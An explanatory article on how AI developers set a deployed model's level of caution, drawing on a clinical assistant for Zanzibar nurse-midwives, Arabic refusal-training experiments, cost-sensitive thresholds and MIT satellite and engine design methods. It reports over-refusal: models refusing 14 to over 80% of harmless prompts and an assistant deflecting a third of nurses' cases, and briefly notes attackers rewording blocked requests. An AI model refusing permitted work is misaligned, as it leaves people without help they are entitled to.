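# How AI developers choose and justify how cautious a deployed model should be

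## What a deployment point is and why measurement alone does not choose it

Companies that build AI models decide before each release how cautious the product will be. They can train a model to refuse more requests, put a filter in front of it, limit what it can do, or hold it back for more testing. Each option has a drawback, whether it leaves legitimate questions unanswered, makes the service slower or more expensive, or delays the release. A model's deployment point is the setting at which the company releases it, meaning the model together with its safeguards as people encounter them.

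MAM-AI, an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, is a small-scale example of this choice. Clinics there cannot count on an internet connection, so the assistant runs entirely on an Android device. It searches 87 clinical guideline documents for passages relevant to a nurse's question, and a small language model uses them to write an answer with citations. In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) compared two Google models of the same size to write the answers and chose Gemma 4, although Gemma 3n was more helpful.

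The main test used 312 patient cases that nurses in Kenya wrote. Ren ran each model under three versions of its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. A separate language model graded the answers on how many of an expert's key facts they contained and how much harm they could do. Across the three prompts, it flagged 4, 11 and 15 of Gemma 3n's answers as ones that would hurt a patient if a nurse followed them, and 0, 1 and 0 of Gemma 4's. Another AI model re-examined every flagged answer. It confirmed about 21 of Gemma 3n's 30 as serious errors, including a syphilis treatment at roughly a tenth of the correct dose. It cleared Gemma 4's one flagged answer, which described ordinary first aid for a choking child. In a second test, on 2,989 questions with the right guideline passages supplied, Gemma 3n contradicted or went beyond its sources in 6.3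 to 6.7% of answers, compared with 2.6 to 3.6% for Gemma 4.

Late funding stopped a planned study with nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, so nobody knows how the assistant performs in a clinic. No clinician has reviewed its answers. The evaluation was in English although the setting is Swahili-speaking, and all the timings come from one high-end tablet. The gap between the models is wide enough that a few grading mistakes would not reverse it, but 312 written cases cannot show how often nurses would receive dangerous advice in practice.

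### The settings a developer can adjust

Choosing between two finished models is the simplest version of the decision. Most developers also have several settings to adjust within one product, and the settings interact.

Training is the deepest way to change how cautious a model is, but a developer cannot infer a training step's effect from what it did to someone else's model. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) trained five models that handle Arabic and measured how often each refused harmless and harmful prompts. Training on refusals alone soon made every model refuse more than 80% of harmless prompts. Mixing in helpful examples brought the models back to refusing about 90 to 93% of harmful prompts and 14 to 23% of harmless ones. After a further round of training on pairs of better and worse answers, one Qwen model refused fewer prompts of both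 kinds, while Llama refused more of both.

A safety classifier is a separate AI system that scores requests or answers and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful content, but also more harmless content. The system prompt is easier to change and can greatly affect the answers. Gemma 4 answered a third of the Kenyan cases under its first prompt by telling the nurse to see a doctor. Ren rewrote the prompt to address a clinician and to require first-line treatment before any referral. Such answers fell to 3%, and the share of key facts that the answers included rose from 14% to 28%.

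Tools and permissions are settings too. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for judging deployed language models, gives the example of a customer-service assistant that may draft an explanation of a refund but may not issue the refund without a separate check. A developer also chooses whether to open a model to everyone, to selected users, or only for certain uses, and when to release it. Ren withdrew a version of the prompt that covered both English and Swahili because nobody had evaluated it in Swahili, which leaves Swahili speakers waiting for a tool meant for their own clinics.

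### Two kinds of error, and the options worth keeping

A safeguard that sorts requests can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless request that the model or its safeguards block, refuse or downgrade. A false negative is a harmful request that gets through. When Gemma 4 sent the nurse to a doctor for no good reason, that was a false positive. Gemma 3n's wrong doses were neither, because the questions were harmless and the model answered them incorrectly. A developer has to count such errors separately.

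Judging harm by the refusal rate alone can overstate it. Zbib and colleagues had people sort 44 responses that did not effectively refuse harmful prompts. They found that 25 were harmful or enabling, while the other 19 were partial refusals, confused replies or safe redirections.

Once a developer has measured several options on several attributes, it can rule some out without any argument about values. One option dominates another if it does at least as well on every attribute and better on at least one. The options that no other option dominates form the Pareto frontier. Ren's results on the Kenyan cases illustrate this. "Rewritten" below is the prompt that MAM-AI uses, and "extended" adds a structure for the consultation.

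| Model and prompt | Key facts given | Questions deflected | Potentially harmful answers | Dangerous answers (of 312) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, original | 14% | 32.7% | 12.8% | 0 |
| Gemma 4, rewritten (chosen) | 28% | 3.2% | 15.7% | 1 |
| Gemma 4, extended | 34% | 1.6% | 17.0% | 0 |
| Gemma 3n, original | 30% | 1.9% | 24.4% | 4 |
| Gemma 3n, rewritten | 35% | 0.6% | 31.4% | 11 |
| Gemma 3n, extended | 39% | 0.0% | 28.8% | 15 |
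| Qwen3.5-397B, extended (server only) | 55% | 0.0% | 4.2% | 0 |

Among the six options that fit on the device, Gemma 4 with the extended prompt beats Gemma 3n with the original prompt in all four columns, so this evidence gives no reason to pick the latter. None of the other five is beaten in all four columns by any single alternative. The chosen option comes close, because Gemma 4 with the extended prompt does better in three columns and worse only on potentially harmful answers (17.0% against 15.7%).

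Which options remain on the frontier depends on which measures the developer includes. Gemma 3n with its original prompt scores higher than any version of Gemma 4 on HealthBench, a test with scoring rules written by physicians, so adding HealthBench scores to the table returns that eliminated option to the frontier. The large Qwen model dominates every option above it in the table only if the comparison leaves out the ability to work without a connection, which MAM-AI was built to provide.

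Better technology can move the frontier outward, but in 2024 it was unclear how far. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) has a section headed "Safety-Performance Trade-offs Are Poorly Understood". Its open questions include how to measure safety well, which "knobs" let a developer trade safety against performance, and whether a model could excel in some fields while staying ignorant of dangerous ones. Others are how the trade-offs vary with the context of use, and whether they are fundamental or better methods could remove them. The evidence it cites is mixed. One training method had improved both helpfulness and harmlessness over its predecessors, while other researchers argued that safety would always demand large sacrifices.

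The evidence on whether developers can avoid trading safety for helpfulness is still mixed. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that across many ways of training AI agents, safety fell about in proportion as helpfulness rose. Training for both at once only moved the model to another point on the same line. Yet some simple behaviour scores well on both, such as gathering information and then offering the user clear options before acting, which suggests that the training methods are at least partly responsible for the trade-off. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) describes a model that stayed safe on safety prompts by being useless, with more than 30% of its responses earning the lowest score for helpfulness, and proposes a training method to reduce that loss. In Ren's tests,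 Gemma models became both more helpful and less harmful as their size increased from 2 billion to about 30 billion parameters. A developer who can afford a larger model should take gains like these first, but will still have to choose a balance between safety and helpfulness.

### The exchange rate

A decision maker still has to judge how bad one kind of error is compared with the other. An exchange rate expresses this judgement as the number of false positives they would accept to avoid one false negative.

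With that number in hand, the rule for a single request is short. Write C_FP for the cost of a false positive, C_FN for the cost of a false negative and p for the probability that the request is harmful. Blocking is a mistake only if the request is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Letting the request through is a mistake only if it is harmful, so that costs p × C_FN on average. Blocking is the cheaper course when

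p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the standard derivation of the threshold. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If missing a harmful request is 99 times worse than blocking a harmless one, the threshold falls to 1%, and the developer should block requests that are 99% likely to be harmless. Similarly, in Elkan's example, a bank may sensibly decline a large credit-card payment even though it is probably genuine. A safety margin is the range of probably harmless requests that a developer deliberately blocks to miss fewer harmful ones.

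The rule can fail if the probabilities are wrong or the costs are not measured from the same baseline. Elkan notes that some common classifiers rank cases well but give probabilities far too close to 0 or 1, in which case it is better to find the cut-off by experiment. Elkan also shows a baseline error in a well-known dataset of German loan applicants, which sets the cost of approving a defaulter at 5, rejecting a good customer at 1, and making a correct decision at 0. Rejecting an applicant has the same effect on the bank's cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both rejections should have the same cost. A developer who counts a blocked user as lost revenue and a blocked attacker as zero can make the same mistake.

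The better setting can depend on the exchange rate between missed harmful requests and blocked harmless ones, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 10 of every million requests are harmful. Setting A catches 90% of them and blocks 500 harmless requests, while setting B catches 99% and blocks 5,000. Per million requests, A misses one harmful request on average and B misses 0.1. If a false positive counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as C units, the total is 500 + C for A and 5,000 + 0.1C for B. The totals are equal when C is 5,000, so A is better below that value and B is better above it. When C is 1,000, the total is 1,500 for A and 5,100 for B. When C is 20,000, it is 20,500 for A and 7,000 for B.

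The threshold rule gives the same answer. Moving from A to B blocks 4,500 more harmless requests and 0.9 more harmful ones, so one in 5,001 of the extra blocked requests is harmful. That is the threshold when a miss is considered 5,000 times as bad as a false positive. Two developers could agree on every measurement here and still release at different settings without either making a factual error.

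Real measurements, including those Anthropic has published for its Constitutional Classifiers, also leave the choice of deployment point open. When Zbib and colleagues raised their target from refusing 90% of harmful prompts to refusing 95%, refusals of harmless prompts rose by 7.8 to 23.4 percentage points, depending on the model, and one model could not reach 95% at any setting they tried. They decline to call either target correct, because "a deployment owner must set the target from its own costs".

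In Zanzibar, the choice of Gemma 4 over Gemma 3n was contestable under the original prompt but fairly easy after Ren rewrote it. Under the original prompt, Gemma 4 deflected about 96 more of the 312 questions and gave four fewer dangerous answers, so preferring it on those two counts meant treating one dangerous answer as worse than 24 deflections. Under the rewritten prompt, it deflected only about eight more questions and gave ten fewer dangerous answers. Gemma 3n still supplied more of the key facts, but on deflections and dangerous answers it would now be the better choice only if a deflection were worse than a dangerous answer.

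### Attackers respond to the setting

The invented example fixed the number of harmful requests at ten per million. If a hundred arrive instead, and both settings catch the same shares as before, B prevents nine misses rather than 0.9 for the same number of extra harmless blocks. The break-even cost of a miss drops from 5,000 to 500. The share of A's blocked requests that are harmful rises from under 2% to about 15%, even though the classifier is unchanged. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, therefore recommend that tests of deepfake defences report that share at stated rates of attack. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, made the same point about software that detects break-ins to computer networks. Their method finds the software's best operating point from the costs of mistakes and the prior probability of an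 intrusion, which measures how hostile the environment is.

Elkan gives a formula for adjusting a classifier's probabilities when the proportion of harmful cases changes. The formula assumes that nothing else changes, including what harmful requests look like. People who attack AI models break that assumption. They reword a blocked request and try again, or they learn which products are strict and go elsewhere. The setting therefore affects how many harmful requests arrive and what they look like.

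Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003), in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared the plain cost calculation with game theory, which models each side as anticipating the other. Firms usually paid less when they used game theory, because the plain calculation often left the system too strict or too loose. But game theory requires estimates of what each attacker stands to gain, which are hard to obtain. *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory* proves that in many environments the simpler tools handle strategic opponents just as well. A developer's measured catch rate describes only the attacks in the test, so if attackers change their methods, a deployment point that was right at release can become wrong within weeks, even if the exchange rate stays the same.

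### The same model in different places

The right deployment point also depends on where people will use the model. Abbas and colleagues describe each setting with a six-part deployment profile: the mix of requests, the computing budget, a limit on response time, a limit on the exposure of private data, the tolerated probability of each critical kind of failure, and the human oversight available. They sketch five settings. Moderate failure rates are acceptable in a research assistant because users can often check its answers themselves. The main concern is privacy for a company running models on its own machines, and unauthorised actions for a support system that can act. General office work has no single dominant risk. The fifth setting, an offline clinical assistant, is nearly the same as MAM-AI, and they recommend that such a system "abstain aggressively" and pass cases to a clinician.

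Ren did nearly the opposite. With its first prompt, MAM-AI abstained aggressively, and Ren treated that as the main fault to fix, because the person asking is the clinician and specialist backup is often limited. The last part of the profile, the oversight available, partly reconciles the two approaches, since referral is a cautious answer only where there is somebody to refer to. *RADE* is a conceptual paper with no experiments, and its five settings are more useful as starting points for thinking than as instructions to follow.

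Abbas and colleagues also object to putting every harm into a single sum. They would include wasted staff time in the sum, but would cap the probability of a severe clinical error however useful the model is. In the invented example, a cap of half a missed harmful request per million would rule out setting A, however many harmless requests setting B blocked. The cap prevents severe harms from being traded for small conveniences, but choosing its level still involves a tradeoff. Setting it at 0.5 rather than 2 means accepting 4,500 more false positives to avoid 0.9 of a miss.

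A system can stay within its cap on average and still fail one group of users badly, so Abbas and colleagues want the caps to hold for every affected group. In the Arabic experiments, for example, the model Fanar after training refused about 90% of harmful prompts in a test set mostly in standard written Arabic, but 53% in a separate test in Arabizi, which is Arabic typed in Latin letters.

Abbas and colleagues say that the caps, the costs and the exchange rate are value judgements, and that the operator has an interest in all of them because looser caps and lower costs make more products look fit for release. Depending on the field, they want regulators, independent reviewers or the people who bear the risk to help set the numbers. At the least, they want the operator to publish the numbers with its reasons so that others can contest them.

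## Comparing thousands of designs before choosing one: MIT's satellite studies

Satellite engineers also must choose one design before they can be sure how it will perform, and they can rarely repair it after launch. Around 2000, they usually picked a baseline design and made small changes to it, which tends to produce the best version of the first idea and leaves other ideas unexamined. Between 1999 and 2004, a research consortium at MIT developed an alternative called multi-attribute tradespace exploration. Engineers establish which attributes matter to the satellite's users, calculate how thousands of possible designs would perform on them, and only then narrow the choice. Ross and Hastings (2005), in *The Tradespace Exploration Paradigm*, argue that this helps designers compare the physics of the candidates and keeps their attention on the system's value to the people who need it.

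A graduate class at MIT first applied the whole process in spring 2002, as Ross, Hastings and colleagues (2004) describe in *Multi-Attribute Tradespace Exploration as Front End for Effective Space System Design*. The class designed X-TOS, a satellite to carry three Air Force Research Laboratory instruments through the upper atmosphere. The instruments would measure air density there to help scientists better predict when and where dead satellites fall back to Earth.

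### Finding out what the user wants

The process starts by listing the people whose preferences might count. Ross and colleagues distinguish the user, the customer who pays, the firm that builds the system, its designers, and outsiders such as Congress or the public. For teaching purposes, the X-TOS class considered only the user. Kevin Ray of the Air Force laboratory represented the scientists who would work with the data, and he and the class settled on five attributes after several discussions.

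| Attribute | Best value | Worst value |
|---|---|---|
| Time between first and last measurement | 132 months | 0 months |
| Altitude of measurements | 150 km | 1,000 km |
| Spread of latitudes covered | 180° | 0° |
| Time near the equator each day | 24 hours | 0 hours |
| Delay before sending data down | 1 hour | 120 hours |

The next step is to convert each attribute into a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how much the user values a given level of it. Zero is the worst level the user would still accept, which rules out any design below it. Differences between utilities are meaningful but ratios are not, as with degrees Celsius, so a utility of 0.5 is not necessarily half as good as a utility of 1.

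To find the utilities, the class used an interview built on imaginary lotteries, which McManus (2004) describes in *Space System Architecture*, the consortium's final report. For the spread of latitudes, Ray had to imagine that a sensor on a boat could do the satellite's job. The boat would cover all 180 degrees if it sailed and none if a seamen's strike kept it in port. The satellite had a 50% chance of covering 30 degrees and a 50% chance of covering none. Ray chose the boat when it had a 45% chance of sailing and the satellite when the boat's chance was 10%. Further questions narrowed the range until he preferred the satellite at 20% and the boat at 25%. The researchers did not trust the method to resolve differences smaller than five percentage points, so they stopped there and assumed he would be indifferent at 22.5%.

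If he is indifferent, the two lotteries have the same expected utility. The boat's is 0.225 × 1 and the satellite's is 0.5 × U(30°), so U(30°) is 0.45. A sixth of the full range of latitudes was worth nearly half of the full benefit to him. Repeating the exercise at other values gives a curve. The whole interview took two hours.

Both options are gambles because people tend to misjudge certainties and very small or very large probabilities. The calculation also assumes that the user neither seeks nor avoids risk for its own sake, and the far-fetched story is meant to remove any reason to do so. According to McManus, the consortium had to rule out about half of its potential interviewees because they would not suspend disbelief or were too close to some part of the problem. Even a suitable person's answers can vary slightly from day to day. In a study of a space-based radar, a researcher gave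 one user the same interview twice and also had the user sketch the curves by hand twice. The two interviews produced similar but not identical curves, and the sketched curves bent more gently than either.

### Combining the attributes into one score

The interviewer also needs a weight for each attribute. To get it, they describe a design with that attribute at its best level and all the others at their worst, and ask for its overall utility. The formula for the combined score is

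KU + 1 = ∏ (K kᵢ Uᵢ + 1).

U is the overall utility of a design, Uᵢ is its utility on attribute i, and kᵢ is the weight of that attribute. ∏ means that the brackets for all the attributes are multiplied together. The constant K is set so that a design with the best level of every attribute scores 1, which requires K + 1 = ∏ (K kᵢ + 1). If the weights add up to 1, K is zero and the formula reduces to a weighted sum. If they add up to less than 1, K is positive, and the user gets little satisfaction from a design that does well on only some attributes. If they add up to more than 1, K is between −1 and 0, and excellence on one attribute can make up for weakness on another.

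If two attributes each have a weight of 0.3, then K + 1 = (0.3K + 1)², which gives K = 0.4 / 0.09, or about 4.44. For a balanced design with a utility of 0.5 on both attributes, KU + 1 = (4.44 × 0.3 × 0.5 + 1)², or about 2.78, so the overall utility U is 1.78 / 4.44 = 0.40. A lopsided design with utilities of 0.9 and 0.1 scores only 0.34, although a simple average would rate both designs at 0.5. If both weights are 0.7 instead, K is about −0.82, and the lopsided design scores higher than the balanced one, at 0.66 compared with 0.60.

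The formula therefore allows the exchange rate between two attributes to vary, whereas a weighted sum keeps it constant. With weights of 0.3, a small gain on the lopsided design's weak attribute is worth about twice as much as the same gain on its strong one, while for the balanced design the two gains are worth the same. A varying rate fits many real preferences better than a fixed one. However, the formula holds only if the user's trade-off between any two attributes does not depend on the level of a third. This is hard to verify, and the interview software only makes spot checks.

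X-TOS did not need the refinement, because Ray's weights gave a K of 0.07, which made the function practically a weighted sum. In a related study, B-TOS, K was −0.998 and one attribute that every serious candidate satisfied had a weight close to 1, so all the competitive designs scored between 0.99 and 0.99999. The ranking was still valid, but McManus found the scores hard to interpret and impossible to present.

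### 50,488 designs and a change of mind

The class then listed the design variables, which were the choices it controlled. These were the highest and lowest points of the orbit, its tilt, the antenna, the communication network, the power source, the type of propulsion, how much the satellite could manoeuvre, and whether to fly one satellite or two. Because each extra variable multiplies the number of combinations, the class kept the ones that most influenced the attributes. It wrote software to calculate the attributes, utility and cost of each design, and evaluated 50,488 designs within hours on personal computers.

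The class did not consider every possible design. It allowed at most two satellites per mission and required them to be identical, which ruled out pairing a long-lived satellite in a high orbit with a short-lived one in a low orbit. In the course text *"SSPARC Book" Material for Lecture 5* (2004), McManus concedes that such shortcuts go against the purpose of the method, which is to find designs that experts would have overlooked. He also concludes that they did no harm here, since a second satellite added little value for its cost.

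When the class plotted the designs by cost and utility, a single design was both the cheapest and the best. The class had expected a frontier along which better missions cost more. They had also expected a trade-off between altitude and lifespan, because low orbits give the most valuable data but drag soon brings a satellite down from them. However, Ray's answers had given lifespan the lowest weight of the five attributes, so flying lower always raised the score. This design carried the most manoeuvring capacity that the analysis allowed and flew as low as it could while still lasting the minimum of six months.

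The class also used the plot to check an earlier decision. In 1994 the laboratory had flown a similar payload on a satellite called STEP-1 and lost it soon after launch. Some of the satellite's details were unknown, so the class evaluated every possible version, and other designs dominated all of them. Ross and colleagues note that the payload shared STEP-1 with another and may have had to give up some performance. With a plot like this, the laboratory could have seen how much performance it was giving up and whether the saving was worth it.

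The class had already started on detailed design when it showed Ray the chosen satellite. Seeing it made him realise that his answers had understated the importance of lifespan, since a longer mission can observe daily, monthly, yearly and solar cycles. He raised the weight for lifespan from 0.1 to 0.3 and cut the weight for data delay from 0.15 to 0.1. He also redrew part of the lifespan curve, changing the utility of a two-year mission from 0.35 to 0.30 and that of a four-year mission from 0.35 to 0.44.

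Rescoring every design took less than a day. Three designs that had been almost indistinguishable now offered different tradeoffs between cost and lifespan. The cheapest lasted only the minimum time, while the other two cost more and lasted longer. Only the judgement about lifespan had changed, but somebody now had to make a choice that had previously been automatic.

### When several people have to agree

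The class had to satisfy only Ray's preferences, but most large projects have several parties with a say. The MIT researchers advise against adding up everyone's utilities, for two reasons given in *Guiding Cooperative Stakeholders to Compromise Solutions Using an Interactive Tradespace Exploration Process* (Fitzgerald and Ross, 2013). First, the 0 and 1 on each person's utility scale mark that person's own limits, so one person's 0.6 is not comparable with another's. Second, Arrow's theorem, a result in voting theory, shows that no way of merging several people's rankings into one meets all of a short list of reasonable conditions, such as not letting one person dictate the result.

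They propose letting the parties negotiate over a shared set of designs, with each design scored separately for each party. Software finds the demand that most hinders agreement, such as a minimum level that rules out an unusually large share of the designs. It then shows the person who made that demand a few ways to relax it and how many designs each would bring back. In their example, two people are choosing a car, and one insists on a top speed of at least 130 mph while the other would accept 100. The first person could lower the limit to 115 or 100, or keep it. Keeping a limit is always an option, because relaxing some limits would make a mission fail. The cycle repeats until no useful concession remains, and the parties then choose among the remaining designs.

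As an example of what can happen without agreement, they cite the US Air Force's space-based radar program, which ended in 2005 because the parties could not agree on how to operate it. There is little evidence that a shared plot would help. In *Role for Interactive Tradespace Exploration in Multi-Stakeholder Negotiations*, Ross, McManus and colleagues (2010) tried an interactive version on two aerospace cases and reported that it produced compromise designs, revealed unspoken preferences, and made participants more confident in the result. They call these findings preliminary.

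*Recommendations for Framing Multi-Stakeholder Tradespace Exploration* (Fitzgerald and Ross, 2016) covers how to begin the negotiation. It suggests that the parties build the model together, so that none of them can dispute inconvenient facts later. It also suggests that each party work out what it would do if the talks failed, and compare every design with that. Otherwise people tend to measure each offer against their own favourite design, so any compromise looks like a loss.

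### Testing a design against changing circumstances

A satellite may operate for a decade, and its users' needs and circumstances will change in that time. The researchers account for this with epoch-era analysis. An epoch is a period in which needs, technology and other conditions stay fixed, and an era is a sequence of epochs. Engineers rescore all the designs for each epoch and look for those that score well across epochs. *Responsive systems comparison method*, a study of a satellite radar system, evaluated several thousand designs per epoch.

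In *Revisiting the Tradespace Exploration Paradigm*, Ross, McManus and colleagues describe simple measures for comparing the results. One is the number of epochs in which a design is on the Pareto frontier. A looser version also counts epochs in which the design comes within a set percentage of the frontier. Another measure is the share of designs that remain acceptable in an epoch, and a low share is a sign that the conditions are difficult. In an X-TOS example, they supposed that low-altitude data became more important. The frontier shrank to a single design that they had already favoured under the original needs, so a team that had chosen it would have had no reason to regret it.

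The same rescoring helps when nobody knows the users' preferences. SpaceTug, a proposed vehicle for moving other satellites between orbits, had no users to interview, so the team invented five with different priorities. For the standard user, who gave response time a weight of 0.1, vehicles with electric propulsion offered high utility at moderate cost. For a user who gave it 0.6, electric propulsion was too slow to consider. The team could tell a future buyer that the decision would depend on how much speed mattered, even without knowing which user was right.

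### Weak points and the researchers' replies

The X-TOS story can also count against the method, because if a careful user can misstate a central preference in a two-hour interview, the first set of scores deserves little trust. McManus replies that the method was never meant to record the user's needs perfectly, since they may be half-formed anyway, and that fast rescoring lets people correct themselves once they see the consequences. That is persuasive for an honest user with nothing to gain from a particular answer. But anyone who can change the weights after seeing which design wins can also pick a winner first and find weights to suit it. The X-TOS reports print the old and new weights side by side with the reason for the change, so readers can judge whether the revision was reasonable.

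The models can also contain errors. In the X-TOS software, orbits that should have been circular drifted into ellipses because two programs used slightly different constants for the Earth. A missing size limit produced a satellite 60 feet long. Both mistakes were easy to notice, but others may not be. The cost estimates were known to be crude, and different cost models disagreed by large factors. McManus therefore recommends using costs only to rank designs, and looking at designs near the frontier as well as on it, since a small correction could change which ones are best. For SpaceTug, the researchers also picked six designs and varied every uncertain number in the model to see how much each design's cost and utility could change. Doing that for a whole tradespace would have made an already large data set many times larger.

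So much data is hard to interpret. Ross and colleagues admitted in *Revisiting the Tradespace Exploration Paradigm* that techniques for drawing conclusions had lagged behind the ability to generate results, and that for years researchers had passed these techniques on by word of mouth or copied them from earlier projects. They replaced this informal practice with a fixed list of questions for analysts. The questions cover whether good designs exist, their strengths and weaknesses, whether cheaper ones are possible, change over time, uncertainty, and how to begin detailed work. They reported that working through such questions was much faster and more complete than exploring the data freely. They also warned that the data show only correlations, so experts have to explain the causes.

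*Hyper Space Exploration* (2018), a paper from outside the group, argues that established methods take their utility and cost figures from expert interviews instead of simulated prototypes, and usually neglect trade-offs between individual attributes. The first criticism is only partly fair to X-TOS, which simulated orbits and used interviews only for preferences. The second is stronger. In A-TOS, an earlier study of a swarm of small satellites with three scientific missions, the designs with the highest scores almost entirely neglected one of the missions. The overall scores didn't show this, and the researchers noticed it because they went back and plotted the missions against each other.

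### Applying the steps to an AI model

AI developers have no method as settled as this one. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) reports that there is no standard framework for reasoning about, justifying or documenting the trade-offs between speed, novelty and safety in open-ended systems, which are designed to keep generating new behaviour. It warns that if nobody makes the choice explicitly, a system may favour speed or novelty by default. Most of the X-TOS steps have a fairly direct counterpart in the release of an AI model.

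| Step | X-TOS | A deployed AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Name the decision makers | One scientist | Developer, customers, users, and people whom misuse could harm |
| Agree on attributes and ranges | Five properties of the data | For example, harmless requests refused, resistance to misuse, speed and price |
| Interview for utilities and weights | Lottery questions | The same kind of question about refusals and missed attacks |
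| List the design variables | Orbit, propulsion, antenna and so on | Training, classifier threshold, system prompt, tools, access |
| Score the combinations | Simulation of 50,488 designs | Tests of each setting, including attempts to break it |
| Examine the frontier | Utility against cost | The same, with delay as a further cost |
| Rescore when something changes | Less than a day | After a new kind of attack, a new group of users or a change in priorities |

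The first row requires a change to the method. Ross and colleagues assume that outsiders such as the public have little stake in any one satellite. But people who never use an AI model can be victims of a crime it helps someone commit, so a developer has more reason to find out what they would accept, for instance through surveys.

Scoring the combinations is much harder. Suppose a developer has three trained versions of a model, four classifier thresholds, three system prompts, two sets of tools and three levels of access. That makes 216 settings. If a team of specialists needed two weeks to attack each one, testing them all would take more than eight years. In practice, developers test only a few, as Ren did for MAM-AI.

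*IDDMBSE* (2026) describes the same difficulty in autonomous machines with learned components. Some components have no workable model for calculating their performance, and testing everything in simulation instead would require a number of runs that grows combinatorially with the number of design variables. The paper proposes using equations to narrow the options for those parts of the design that can be modeled well. A finished candidate must then pass mathematical verification, statistical testing and monitoring in operation.

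An AI developer can divide the work in a similar way. Once it has a classifier's scores for a fixed set of requests, it can calculate both error rates at every threshold without running the classifier again. To learn the effect of a new training run, it has to train the model and test it, because the effect varies from model to model, as it did in the Arabic experiments.

Resistance to misuse also differs from the X-TOS attributes because physics determines how long a satellite stays in orbit, whereas an estimate of how well a model resists misuse depends on who attacked it, for how long and with what methods. If one team fails to break a safeguard in a week, a better team might still break it in a month. Estimates for two settings are comparable only if testers put similar effort into attacking each. Because attackers adapt, a developer can treat new attack methods as separate epochs and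 rescore its options for each, but it has to guess what those methods will be.

The lottery interview is also hard to use here, because the worst misuse of an AI model involves very small probabilities and very large harms. The MIT researchers avoided very small probabilities because people judge them badly. Someone who can say whether they prefer a 20% chance of a boat sailing to a satellite may have no stable answer when the question is about one missed request in ten million.

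Rescoring is the easiest part of the method for an AI developer to adopt because it needs no new measurements. A developer that has tested six settings can rank them under several sets of weights in an afternoon, much as the SpaceTug team ranked its designs for invented users. If the same setting comes first every time, the developer does not have to decide which weights are right. Otherwise, it can tell an outsider which weight changes the top setting and at what value.

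## Scoring options with one formula: an aircraft engine and GPT-5's training reward

Anyone who ranks options under several sets of weights still has to decide where the weights should come from. The MIT researchers got theirs from interviews. Value-driven design, which aerospace engineers developed in the 2000s, gets them from economics. Engineers model how a product earns and costs its owner money, then use the resulting formula, called an objective function, to score every design.

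The formula replaces requirements, which are fixed limits such as a maximum weight. *Application of Value-Driven Design to Commercial Aero-Engine Systems* (Cheung, Scanlan and colleagues, 2010) compares two sets of vanes for an engine's fan to show how requirements can mislead. Set A weighs 3 kg and lasts 20,000 hours. Set B weighs 1 kg, lasts 19,990 hours and is otherwise identical. If the vanes must weigh no more than 3 kg and last at least 20,000 hours, A passes and B fails, although B is two-thirds lighter and lasts only ten hours less.

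Requirements also let teams work against each other. Moore (2013), in *Exploring the Impact of Value Function Uncertainty in Complex Engineered Systems*, imagines a car whose suspension team spends $2,000 on lighter materials to save 50 pounds, while the engine team saves $1,800 with cheaper materials that add 75 pounds. Each change looks reasonable alone, but together they make the car $200 more expensive and 25 pounds heavier. The suspension team paid $40 for each pound it removed, while the engine team saved only $24 for each pound it added. Value-driven design gives all teams the same price per pound, and no single price justifies both changes. The suspension change is worthwhile only if removing a pound is worth at least $40, and the engine change only if it is worth at most $24.

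### What an engine is worth

Cheung and colleagues, who came mostly from the University of Southampton and worked with the engine maker Rolls-Royce, built a value model for an airliner with 110 to 190 seats. They gave it a route network like that of Alaska Airlines. The model calculates a quantity called surplus value:

surplus value = Dₚ × N × [D꜀ × F × (R − C − L − T) − M] − development cost.

The inner brackets hold the profit on one flight. R is the revenue, C the operating cost, L the expected cost of delays and cancellations, and T a tax on noise and emissions. F is the number of flights a year, M the cost of manufacturing one aircraft with its engines, and N the number of aircraft. D꜀ converts a single year's money into its value over the life of the programme for the airline, and Dₚ does the same for the manufacturers.

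The formula treats the airline, the aircraft maker and the engine maker as a single imaginary company. According to the theory behind it, the engine that earns this company the most also earns the real engine maker the most, so nobody has to predict how the firms will divide the profit. That simplification depends on several assumptions, and the study leaves out competition between manufacturers. The market model contains no engineering, and Cheung and colleagues say an economist should be able to build it without knowing how a jet engine works.

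A separate set of equations links the engine to the market. Engine weight, for example, affects the weight of the aircraft, which affects fuel burn, and so operating cost. To find out what a unit of engine weight is worth, engineers change it slightly in the model and see how much surplus value moves. In symbols, if π is surplus value, the xᵢ are attributes of the aircraft and y is one attribute of the engine, the exchange rate for y is

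∑ (∂π/∂xᵢ) × (∂xᵢ/∂y).

The engine team can then derive rates for the turbine team in the same way, and the turbine team for whoever designs the blades. Each team receives a short table. Cheung and colleagues give this illustrative one for a component:

| Attribute | Current design | Dollars per unit | Contribution ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 90% | 150,000 | 135,000 |
| Weight | 700 | −130 | −91,000 |
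| Reliability | 1,500 | 2.3 | 3,450 |
| Maintainability | 7.8 | −340 | −2,652 |
| Maintenance cost | 500 | −0.5 | −250 |
| Support equipment | 12 | −15 | −180 |
| Manufacturing cost | 700 | −1 | −700 |
| Total | | | 43,668 |

(The original prints the rates for reliability and maintenance cost as 2 and −1, but the figures here follow from the contributions it lists.) One percentage point of efficiency is worth $1,500 and one unit of weight costs $130, so the team should accept up to 11 extra units of weight to gain a point of efficiency. It can work this out without asking the other teams. The rates measure the effect of small changes, so a team that moves far from the current design needs new ones.

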